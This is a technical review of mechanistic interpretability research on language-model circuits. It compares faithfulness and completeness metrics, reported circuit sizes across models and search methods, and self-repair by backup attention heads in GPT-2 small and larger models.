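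Wu and colleagues consider the extreme scores largely harmless. They found that the worst scores tend to occur on prompts where the model shows little of the behavior, which makes the denominator small. This explains the outliers, but prompts with small margins still matter, because a small discrepancy there can change the answer. Small margins also don't fully explain why circuits fail to reproduce the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had similar margins, and on the indirect object task every circuit still agreed with the model less often on the errors.

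The choice of test prompts adds some noise too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) repeatedly resampled sets of 200 test prompts and scored the same circuit on pairs of resamples. In the median case, the two scores differed by more than 5.6 percentage points in 5% of pairs. With test sets of this size, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one circuit is better than another.

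### Summaries over circuit sizes

Most methods rank all the edges, so they can produce a circuit of any size. Mueller and colleagues therefore compare methods by the whole curve of faithfulness against size. They use two summaries, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

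where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It rewards methods that find components which help with the task. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. It suits researchers who want to explain everything the model does on the task, including what harms its performance. In practice, researchers measure faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% and join the points with straight lines.

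Because CPR has no upper limit, overshoot can dominate it. In the 2025 shared task, one method had a CPR of 3.20 on the indirect object task in Gemma 2 2B, so its circuits must have had a faithfulness above 3 at some sizes. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report an average CPR of 5.6 for their own method on the benchmark's leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. They also criticize CPR because high scores at some sizes can make up for poor ones at others. They propose instead a score that is based on how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight.

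Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found in *Slaying the Hydra* that most of this method's CPR lead over theirs came from overshoot. Across twelve combinations of model and task, its CMD averaged about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for theirs. Random orderings scored about 0.7 in the 2025 shared task, although on different test prompts.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes CMD for penalizing methods that correctly find components that lower performance. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and reduce its faithfulness. The penalty is fair if the goal is a small circuit that behaves like the model, but less fair if the goal is to rank components by importance.

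Both summaries also give little weight to small circuits, because half of the size axis lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. Arora and colleagues point out that a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over that range.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose the circuit recognition score to correct this:

$$\mathrm{CRS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, f(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

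Here $\ell_j$ is the $j$-th circuit size, $f(\ell_j)$ is the faithfulness at that size, and $w_j$ is the spacing between neighboring sizes on a logarithmic scale. Going from 0.1% to 1% of the components then counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, and scores above 1 count as 1. On the benchmark's ten sizes, the weights work out as follows:

| Circuit sizes | Weight in CPR and CMD | Weight in recognition score |
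|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% | 1.4% | 39% |
| 2%, 5%, 10% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 20%, 50%, 100% | 85% | 30% |

The difference can reverse a comparison. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3 1.7B. One shows partial recovery of the behavior even with the smallest circuits, while the other stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the components, then rises past 1.

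| Summary | Early curve | Late, overshooting curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

A curve that is zero at the four smallest circuit sizes loses at most 0.014 on CPR, and a slight overshoot at larger sizes easily makes up for that loss. Its recognition score can be at most 0.61. CMD also ranks the late curve higher here, even though it penalizes overshoot, because it gives the smallest circuits as little weight as CPR does.

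The recognition score counts everything above 1 as 1, so a circuit with three times the model's margin scores the same as one that matches it exactly. A high score therefore doesn't rule out that the remainder strongly suppresses the behavior. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting several summaries of each curve.

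## How small a circuit can be and still reproduce the behavior

One published circuit has nine edges, while another behavior seems to need about half of a model's edges. These results come from different models and tasks, and they count different things, such as connections between attention heads, single neurons or learned features. A published size is only an upper limit, because a better search might find a smaller circuit that scores as well.

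### Edges in GPT-2 small

Khadka compared three ways of searching for circuits on ten behaviors of GPT-2 small. The target was a faithfulness of 0.9 when every edge outside the circuit carried values from a corrupted prompt. The faithfulness score compares whole output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, usually found the smallest circuits. Its circuits needed 67 edges to choose between "he" and "she", 84 to complete a range of years with a later year, 211 for the indirect object task and 502 to complete Python documentation. They contained between 0.2% and 1.6% of the model's edges. ACDC failed on capital cities, where its best circuit scored only 0.72.

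Ranking edges by integrated gradients and keeping the top ones takes much less computation, but it often gave larger circuits. It needed 1,000 edges for the indirect object task. On a simple syllogism, even the top 3,000 edges fell just short of the target, although ACDC had found a circuit of 108 edges. The same behavior can therefore look concentrated or spread out depending on the search method. This is probably because a ranking scores each edge in the intact model, whereas ACDC tests each edge after removing others, so it can drop edges made redundant by those that remain.

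Khadka's own method uses reinforcement learning to train a program that removes edges in batches. Its circuits had 290 to 1,123 edges, and 30–50% of those edges scored too low to be included in a circuit of the same size chosen by attribution score alone. Deleting these low-scoring edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviors. So the highest-scoring edges are not always the ones a small circuit needs.

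Khadka left out induction, the copying of repeated text, because finding a faithful circuit required about 16,000 candidate edges from the ranking, half of all the edges in the model. A better ranking might have required fewer, but the same ranking required only 100 edges for the task with years.

### Benchmark results in larger models

The 2025 shared task used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, and answering multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects and school science questions. Arad and colleagues summarize results over nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, and use values from another prompt for ablation.

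These summaries do not give a minimum size, but they do limit it. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1. If faithfulness stays at least 0.1 away from 1 until the circuit contains a share $k$ of the edges, that area is at least $0.1k$, so

$$k \le 10 \times \mathrm{CMD}$$

The best distance on the indirect object task was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B. Faithfulness therefore came within 0.1 of 1 by the time the circuits held roughly 20% of the edges in GPT-2 small and 10% in Llama, and possibly much earlier. For arithmetic in Llama, the best distance rounded to 0.00, so faithfulness came that close by 5% of the edges. On the harder science questions, the best distance was 0.18, which is too high to show that any circuit smaller than the full model came that close.

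In Llama, a well-chosen tenth of the model can reproduce nearly all of the behavior. Random orderings of the edges scored about 0.75 in GPT-2 small and Llama, which suggests that a random half of the model reproduces almost none of it.

Choosing whole components works less well than choosing edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* lists the benchmark's results for Llama 3.1 8B, where integrated gradients gave an average distance of 0.10 for edges and 0.41 for components. The benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so edges that the task may not need count toward the size limit of a circuit made of components.

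Isolating Path Effects, an entry in the shared task, scored complete paths from the input to the output. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, its distance was 0.02, as good as the best edge methods. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a model about four times as large, its distance was 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the best edge methods. A small set of edges could therefore reproduce the behavior in Qwen when the selected paths could not. The search may have missed the strong paths, or the behavior may run along too many paths for a short list to cover.

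### Single neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* mainly looks for circuits of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that handle subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "does" over "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". The researchers scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs, replacing the activations of neurons outside the circuit with their means.

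A circuit of about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the experiment counted each one separately at every position in the sentence. The circuit therefore contained less than 0.05% of the available nodes.

Part of the improvement came from using the neurons in each MLP layer as the circuit's nodes. The layer applies a nonlinear function to a long list of numbers, the neurons, and then multiplies the result by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of that output vector as nodes, and circuits built from them had to be about 100 times larger. One active neuron can change nearly all of the 4,096 entries, so reproducing its effect may take thousands of them. The nonlinear function also acts on each neuron separately, which may make single neurons more likely to develop distinct roles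 during training.

The rest came from a different attribution score, RelP, which treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a fixed value taken from the actual run. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment, and it found smaller neuron circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, and the pattern was similar in Gemma 2 9B.

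The test ablated only MLP neurons, so all the attention heads kept working. The test of the 26-head circuit for indirect objects ablated only attention heads and left every MLP layer intact. Neither result shows that a small set of heads and neurons would be enough to reproduce the model's behavior if everything else were ablated at once.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. In a separate test, the researchers removed connections between the top 1,000 neurons and had to keep about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness above 0.8.

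They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A cutoff on the attribution scores left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially clear descriptions. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activity of one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. One neuron can therefore have a large influence, but finding the right capital still depends on many others.

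### Learned features

An earlier study, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024), had much less success with learned features. Hanna and Mueller studied sentences that are temporarily ambiguous. In "After the politician signed the bill", for example, "the bill" is the thing signed if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. "The guitarist knew the song" has a similar ambiguity.

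They kept every feature whose score passed a cutoff and set the others to zero. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits had a faithfulness of 0.23 on the first type of sentence and 0.07 on the second. In the much smaller Pythia 70M, a circuit of 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48 on the first type, and a circuit of 155 features had a faithfulness of 0.20 on the second. The circuits got these results even though the test helped them by leaving all features in the earliest layers active.

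Hanna and Mueller think the circuit that scored 3.48 lacked many of the features that favor the comma. They also calculated the ratio for each sentence and then averaged the ratios, so a few sentences with small margins may have raised the score. To score close to 1, circuits needed many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than 1,000 in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

Even so, switching a few of the labelled features on or off reversed Pythia's preference between the two readings. A small group of features can therefore control a choice even if those features alone can't reproduce it.

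The 2026 experiments on subject–verb agreement found feature circuits in Llama that were about as small and faithful as the circuits of 200 neurons. They used a different task from Hanna and Mueller's and replaced features with their means instead of zero. They also tested features from one type of component at a time and allowed error terms (the part of a signal that the features fail to capture) in the circuit. The result therefore does not show that the ambiguous sentences need fewer features than Hanna and Mueller thought.

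### Models trained to be sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make circuits small during training. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. A node in these circuits is a neuron or a single number that a component reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight. To find a circuit, they trained a mask to select nodes, optimizing for both good answers and a small circuit. They fixed the other nodes at their average values over the training text. The target was a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

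The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted general code equally well. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening quote, another records its type, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. These components have only 41 edges in the whole model, so one could almost read the circuit from the weights.

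Other circuits were less self-contained. To determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later attention head detects whether the average is high enough. The six main channels for this computation have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to train leading models this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with layers that translate between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quote mark made the dense model much more likely to choose the other type. This suggests the dense model represents something similar, but does not show that its circuit is equally small.

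Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restricted activity instead of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but lets only the eight most active ones send a signal at each position. For each of 16 prompts, they searched for neurons that preserved the probability of the expected next word with all other neurons set to zero.

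With only 20 neurons kept, the probability averaged 1.01 times that of the intact model. Removing those 20 instead left a median of 12% of the original probability. Only 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons can be active at any one position, which makes the small size of these circuits less remarkable.

The number of neurons needed also varied widely between prompts. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", although removing them left about 90% of the probability. For "door" after "She put on her shoes and ran out the", it took 49 neurons to reach a ratio of 0.95, and another prompt did not reach it with 50. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas the researchers tested the 200 neurons in Llama on sentences not used to select them.

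### Pruning can find circuits that the model does not use

Gao and colleagues' pruning method selects nodes that can perform a task, which may not be the ones the full model uses. Later experiments tested this with small sparse models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, with a weaker advantage on the third. But several of the circuits worked differently from the models they came from.

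A small, accurate circuit can exist for a behavior the model doesn't have. The clearest evidence comes from a nonsense version of a pronoun task. The normal task is to follow a man's name with "he" and a woman's with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answers were "is" for a man and "when" for a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The normal task needed about 10 nodes, so real behaviors may still have smaller circuits.

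Pruning a model to find circuits for real tasks could also change how the parts worked. In the original model, one attention head focused on the name. After pruning, it spread its attention evenly over the text, but the circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. In another circuit, a node that had responded to men's names responded to women's names after pruning. Some circuits also failed on a new kind of prompt that the full model usually answered correctly.

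The final normalization step can make a circuit look smaller than it should. Before calculating the logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream has a length of 50 at right angles to it. Now suppose pruning keeps five of those nodes and reduces the rest of the stream to a length of 1:

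| | Push toward the answer | Rest of the stream | Push after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Pruned circuit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |

The five nodes supply only 5% of the original push, but they produce a stronger answer than all 100 did. A behavior that depends on many weak contributions can therefore appear to depend on a few. With the rescaling fixed at its values from the full model, pruned circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

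These experiments mostly used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. With mean ablation, even the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. Some of the problems may therefore be less severe in the original work.

Gao and colleagues had evidence beyond the pruning score. Their account of the bracket circuit implies that very long lists should dilute the bracket signal and cause mistakes, and the unpruned model did make these mistakes. Removing the circuits they found also severely damaged performance on the tasks. They acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

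The objection applies most directly to methods that choose a circuit using the same score they then report. Korznikov and colleagues did this when they searched for neurons that preserved the probability of a word. The objection applies less to the neuron circuits in Llama, because the researchers ranked neurons by attribution and tested them on separate sentences.

### Comparing the results

| Source | Model and task | Size of circuit | Result | Ablation value |
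|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khadka | GPT-2 small, "he" or "she" | 67 edges | 0.94 (whole distribution) | Another prompt |
| Khadka | GPT-2 small, indirect object | 211 edges | 0.90 (whole distribution) | Another prompt |
| Arad and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | At most about 10% of edges | Within 0.1 of 1 | Another prompt |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | Llama 3.1 8B, verb agreement | About 200 neurons | Near 1 | Mean |
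| Hanna and Mueller | Pythia 70M, ambiguous sentences | 65 and 155 features | 3.48 and 0.20 | Zero |
| Hanna and Mueller | Gemma 2 2B, ambiguous sentences | Over 1,000 features | Close to 1 (smaller circuits: 0.23 and 0.07) | Zero |
| Gao and colleagues | Weight-sparse model, closing strings | 12 nodes, 9 edges | Near-perfect answers | Mean |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Sparse story model, single prompts | 20 neurons | 1.01 (probability) | Zero |

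The sizes in different rows are not directly comparable. An edge in the string-closing circuit is a single weight, while an edge in GPT-2 small can connect two attention heads, each of which has about 197,000 weights. The 67-edge circuit would therefore leave much more computation to explain than the nine-edge circuit even if both had the same number of edges. The circuits are also judged by different criteria. For example, the string-closing circuit only has to give good answers, while Khadka's circuits have to match the model's probabilities for every word.

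Comparisons within a study are more informative, because they can change one thing and keep the rest fixed:

| What changes | What stays the same | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|
| Task | GPT-2 small, edges ranked by integrated gradients | 100 edges for later years, about 16,000 candidates for induction |
| Components | Llama 3.1 8B, verb agreement | About 100 times smaller with neurons than with output entries |
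| Model | Python tasks, similar skill at predicting code | About 16 times smaller in the sparse model |
| Search method | GPT-2 small, simple syllogism | 108 edges with ACDC, more than 3,000 with a ranking |

Sparsity therefore depends on more than the model. The same model can have small circuits for one task and large ones for another, and the same behavior can look sparse in neurons but not in the entries of an MLP layer's output. Training matters, as the weight-sparse models show, but a claim that a model "has sparse circuits" also needs to specify the task, the components and the search method.

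Most of these tasks are also very narrow, such as choosing between two names or two verb forms in a fixed type of sentence. If a model used a different 1% of its edges for each of 100 such tasks, each circuit would be small, but together they would include every edge in the model.

Researchers also tend to study behaviors that are likely to give clean results. The benchmark includes only model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy, and Korznikov and colleagues used prompts where the model gave the expected word a probability of at least 80%. Khadka excluded induction because its circuit was too spread out for the method. Circuits for more typical behaviors may therefore be larger than the published ones.

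## Completeness: what survives when the strongest paths are removed

A small circuit that reproduces a behavior may not be the only part of the network that can produce it. To check, researchers ablate the circuit and run the rest of the network, the reverse of the faithfulness test. If the behavior persists, the circuit is sufficient for it but not necessary. Disabling even a perfectly faithful circuit can therefore fail to remove an unwanted behavior.

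### Versions of the removal test

The strictest version dates from 2022. Wang and colleagues called a circuit complete if the circuit and the full model still behave alike after one removes the same components from both. They measured the remaining difference with an incompleteness score,

$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model, $K$ the set of removed components and $F$ the average margin. A complete circuit has a low score for every $K$ that one can choose from its components. If $K$ is empty, the score is the ordinary gap between circuit and model, which was 0.46 for their circuit of 26 heads. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the score shows how much of the behavior the remainder can produce alone.

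A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But a greedy search, which built up $K$ one component at a time to maximize the score, found subsets scoring up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Most of these subsets mixed heads with different roles and had no obvious interpretation.

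Later studies have often removed only the whole circuit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, adopt this simpler test because a small sample of subsets can give unreliable results. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues express it as a ratio called kill:

$$\mathrm{kill}(C) = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

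Here $m(M \setminus C)$ is the average margin with the circuit ablated, and the other terms are the same as in the faithfulness formula. Kill is 0 if removing the circuit leaves the margin unchanged, and 1 if it lowers the margin as much as ablating everything. It equals one minus the faithfulness of the remainder, so even a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 has a kill of 0 if the remainder also has a faithfulness of 1.

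Kill can exceed 1 because the remainder may lower performance once the circuit is removed. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, which lowered the margin by 3.68. Ablating only the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered it by 4.75, which gives a kill of 1.29. The other 118 heads raised the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. Removing the circuit therefore did more damage than its faithfulness, which works out to only 0.61, would suggest.

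A high kill can also result from damage to parts that the model needs for everything. In GPT-2 small, for example, ablating the first MLP layer is enough to destroy performance on every task in *Slaying the Hydra*. The paper therefore adds a second score, net, which subtracts the average damage to a set $T$ of other tasks:

$$\mathrm{net}(C) = \min\{1, \mathrm{kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\{0, \mathrm{kill}_j(C)\}$$

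Suppose a circuit has a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.3 on four others. The negative score counts as zero, so improving one task cannot make up for damaging another. The average damage to the other tasks is therefore 0.15, and net is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. The first MLP layer would have a kill of about 1 but a net of about 0, because removing it would damage the other tasks about as much.

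### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues explain the gap between faithfulness and completeness by treating circuits as combinations of three kinds of logic gate. The first two match the toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda: component B needs both of its inputs, A₁ and A₂, in an AND gate, and only one of them in an OR gate. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes a share, which in this example is half. A circuit that contains only the edge from A₁ then gets these scores:

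| Gate | Faithfulness (A₂ ablated) | Kill (A₁ ablated) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the OR gate, the circuit is perfectly faithful, but removing it changes nothing. A circuit with both edges scores 1 on both tests for all three gates.

The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, whereas the smallest circuit that passes the removal test contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Most search methods look for small faithful circuits, so they tend to leave out the redundant paths that would preserve the behavior if the circuit were removed. Methods that rank edges by gradient can miss an OR gate entirely, because corrupting either of its edges alone has almost no effect.

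Chen, Yang and colleagues propose searching twice, once by corrupting edges in a clean run and once by restoring edges in a corrupted run. They label an edge AND if only the first search finds it, OR if only the second does, and ADDER if both do. The two searches have to return about the same number of edges, or the method will mislabel some ADDER edges.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, edges with these labels generally behaved as expected. Removing one OR edge did little damage, removing a second AND edge from the same component added little further damage, and removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. Almost all OR edges into a component came from heads with the same role, while AND edges usually came from heads with different roles.

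When the researchers used both directions to choose circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing those circuits did more damage than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, and faithfulness was about the same. However, ACDC found roughly equal numbers of all three types of edge, while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges. Because the mix of gates depended on the search method, these counts are weak evidence about how much redundancy the model contains.

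### Backup heads

Some of the redundancy in GPT-2 small appears only after other components are ablated, unlike in an OR gate, where both inputs are always active. Three heads, called name movers, normally attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and copy the name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a larger direct effect on the answer, and the team called the eight strongest of them backup name movers. This compensation is known as self-repair or the Hydra effect.

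Of the eight heads, four closely resemble the name movers, two attend to both names equally, and two mainly copy the repeated name. Wang and colleagues suggested that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors robustness, but did not test this.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups compensate when the three name movers are removed. The removal lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then repeated the removal with the backups frozen at their outputs from the normal run, so that they could not respond, and the margin fell by another 0.57. The backups therefore repair part of the damage, but the repair is only about half as large as the increase in their direct contribution.

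Gong and colleagues also developed a way to find backups without knowing them in advance. A fully dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head in the intact model, since ablating either has no effect. Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, with the primary heads $S$ present and with them removed, and ranks heads by the increase:

$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

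Here $z_X$ is the list of logits with the components in $X$ ablated, and $u$ is the head being tested. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's original probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change.

This method ranks a randomly chosen known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. The best score from the intact model does so 67% of the time, and scoring heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, does so 76% of the time. The result also depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

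The 94% figure is partly due to how Wang and colleagues identified the known backups, since they also measured effects after removing the name movers. The method was less successful with other mechanisms. Its scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Gong and colleagues then ran the 2022 completeness test for a single $K$, the three name movers. A circuit without backups had an incompleteness score of 0.47. Adding the eight heads their method ranked highest lowered the score to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave about 0.50. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal lowered it further, to 0.18, even though that ranking is worse at identifying the known backups. A good score for one subset therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads.

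*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* complicates the picture of backups. For three of the four backups that resemble name movers, ablating the name movers changed the head's effect on the margin by at most 0.02. These heads may copy names in much the same way, but they did not become more important when the name movers were gone. Other heads changed much more:

| Head | Role in the published circuit | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated |
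|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 2 | Backup | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| Layer 11, head 2 | Backup | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Lowers the right name's logit | −1.25 | +0.27 |

The largest change in the table is in a head that normally suppresses the right answer but stops doing so when the name movers are ablated. Self-repair can therefore come from reduced suppression as well as from inactive backup heads becoming active.

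### Why primary heads can look unimportant

Self-repair also distorts the scores of the heads that normally perform the task. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* defines a head's interaction as its removal effect (from corrupting it in a clean run) minus its restoration effect (from restoring it in a corrupted run).

The strongest name mover, head 9 in layer 9, has a restoration effect of 2.575 but a removal effect of only 0.294. Its interaction is −2.281, meaning it contributes much less when the rest of the model is also processing the clean prompt. It ranks 1st of the 144 heads by restoration and 12th by removal. The four backups that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by restoration but between 15th and 128th by removal.

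Ranking by restoration causes the opposite problem. Nine heads in the circuit help detect that "John" occurs twice. Ranking by removal effect places all nine in the top 26, but ranking by restoration places only one there. The corrupted prompts contain three different names, so no name is repeated and the rest of the model does not use the restored signal.

How closely the two rankings of heads agree depends on the corrupted prompt. With three unrelated names, their correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92. But the swap hides some of the circuit, because a name is still repeated in the corrupted prompt. One induction head ranked second by removal effect with the three-name prompts, but it would drop out of the top 26 with the swap.

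### Scoring heads in sets

*Slaying the Hydra* tries to correct for self-repair with an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw makes it look irrelevant. The comparison correctly identifies her throw as the cause if it holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

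The equivalent in a network is to pin some downstream components at their values from the clean run while ablating a head. Suppose a primary head adds 2 to the margin, and its backup adds nothing in the clean run but adds 1.8 when the primary is ablated. Ablating the primary then lowers the margin by only 0.2. If we first pin the backup at its clean-run output, the same ablation lowers the margin by 2.

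In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers had a removal effect of 0.74 when scored alone, compared with 0.14 for the primary name movers. Averaging over different sets of pinned downstream components reversed the order, with 1.16 for the primaries and 0.60 for the backups.

Testing every combination of ablated and pinned components is impossible in a large model. The paper therefore introduces JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing:

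1. Give every attention head an adjustable number that controls how likely the method is to select it.
2. Add random noise to these numbers and select the $k$ heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to get several sets.
3. If using pinning, choose some of the heads downstream of each set at random and hold them at their clean values.
4. Corrupt each set in a clean run and measure how much the margin falls.
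5. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that increase the damage and lower those of heads that don't.
6. Repeat with smaller sets, for example shrinking from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small.

The large sets can include both a primary head and its backup, so removing them can reveal effects that removing either head alone would miss. The small sets help distinguish important heads from those that just appeared in the same sets. The final ranking sums each head's gradients over the whole run, after limiting the influence of any single step.

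The researchers tested the method on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They combined results across circuit sizes using the circuit recognition score, which gives small circuits more weight. These are the averages over the 15 combinations of model and task, along with the lowest net score:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
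| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The first row favors JuntaLearner because it reports the best-scoring settings for each task and measure, out of dozens of attempts. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner clearly beat the gradient methods on kill but was about level with patching each head separately, which ignores interactions. Its main advantage over patching is speed in large models. On the slowest task in Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14–16 minutes, while patching took 97. It was slower than patching in the two smaller models.

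The circuits that score best on kill differ from those that score best on faithfulness. Matryoshka attribution beat JuntaLearner's default setting on faithfulness in 8 of the 15 cases but lost to it on kill in 12 and on net in 13. Matryoshka attribution learns by ablating everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner learns by ablating the circuit itself. In Qwen3, integrated gradients matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but three of its net scores were negative. It often selected the same heads for different tasks, so removing them did general damage.

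Pinning put the name movers back ahead of their backups, but it was less useful for finding circuits. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3 it raised net but lowered kill and faithfulness. None of the default settings in the table uses pinning. One likely reason for the lower scores is that pinning gives a primary head full credit without requiring its backup to be in the circuit. The kill test lets the rest of the model respond to the removal, so a circuit without the backup does badly. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved all three scores in all three models compared with training on one head at a time.

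### Different circuits that pass the same tests

A search for small circuits also has to choose arbitrarily which edge of an OR gate to keep, so repeated searches may return different circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for these alternatives by searching for a circuit that performed a task with every other edge set to zero, then searching again with a penalty for reusing the same edges.

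For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, they found these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Accuracy is how often the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Both circuits appear to be sufficient and necessary. Eight other tasks also had pairs of accurate circuits, with overlaps of 5–11%.

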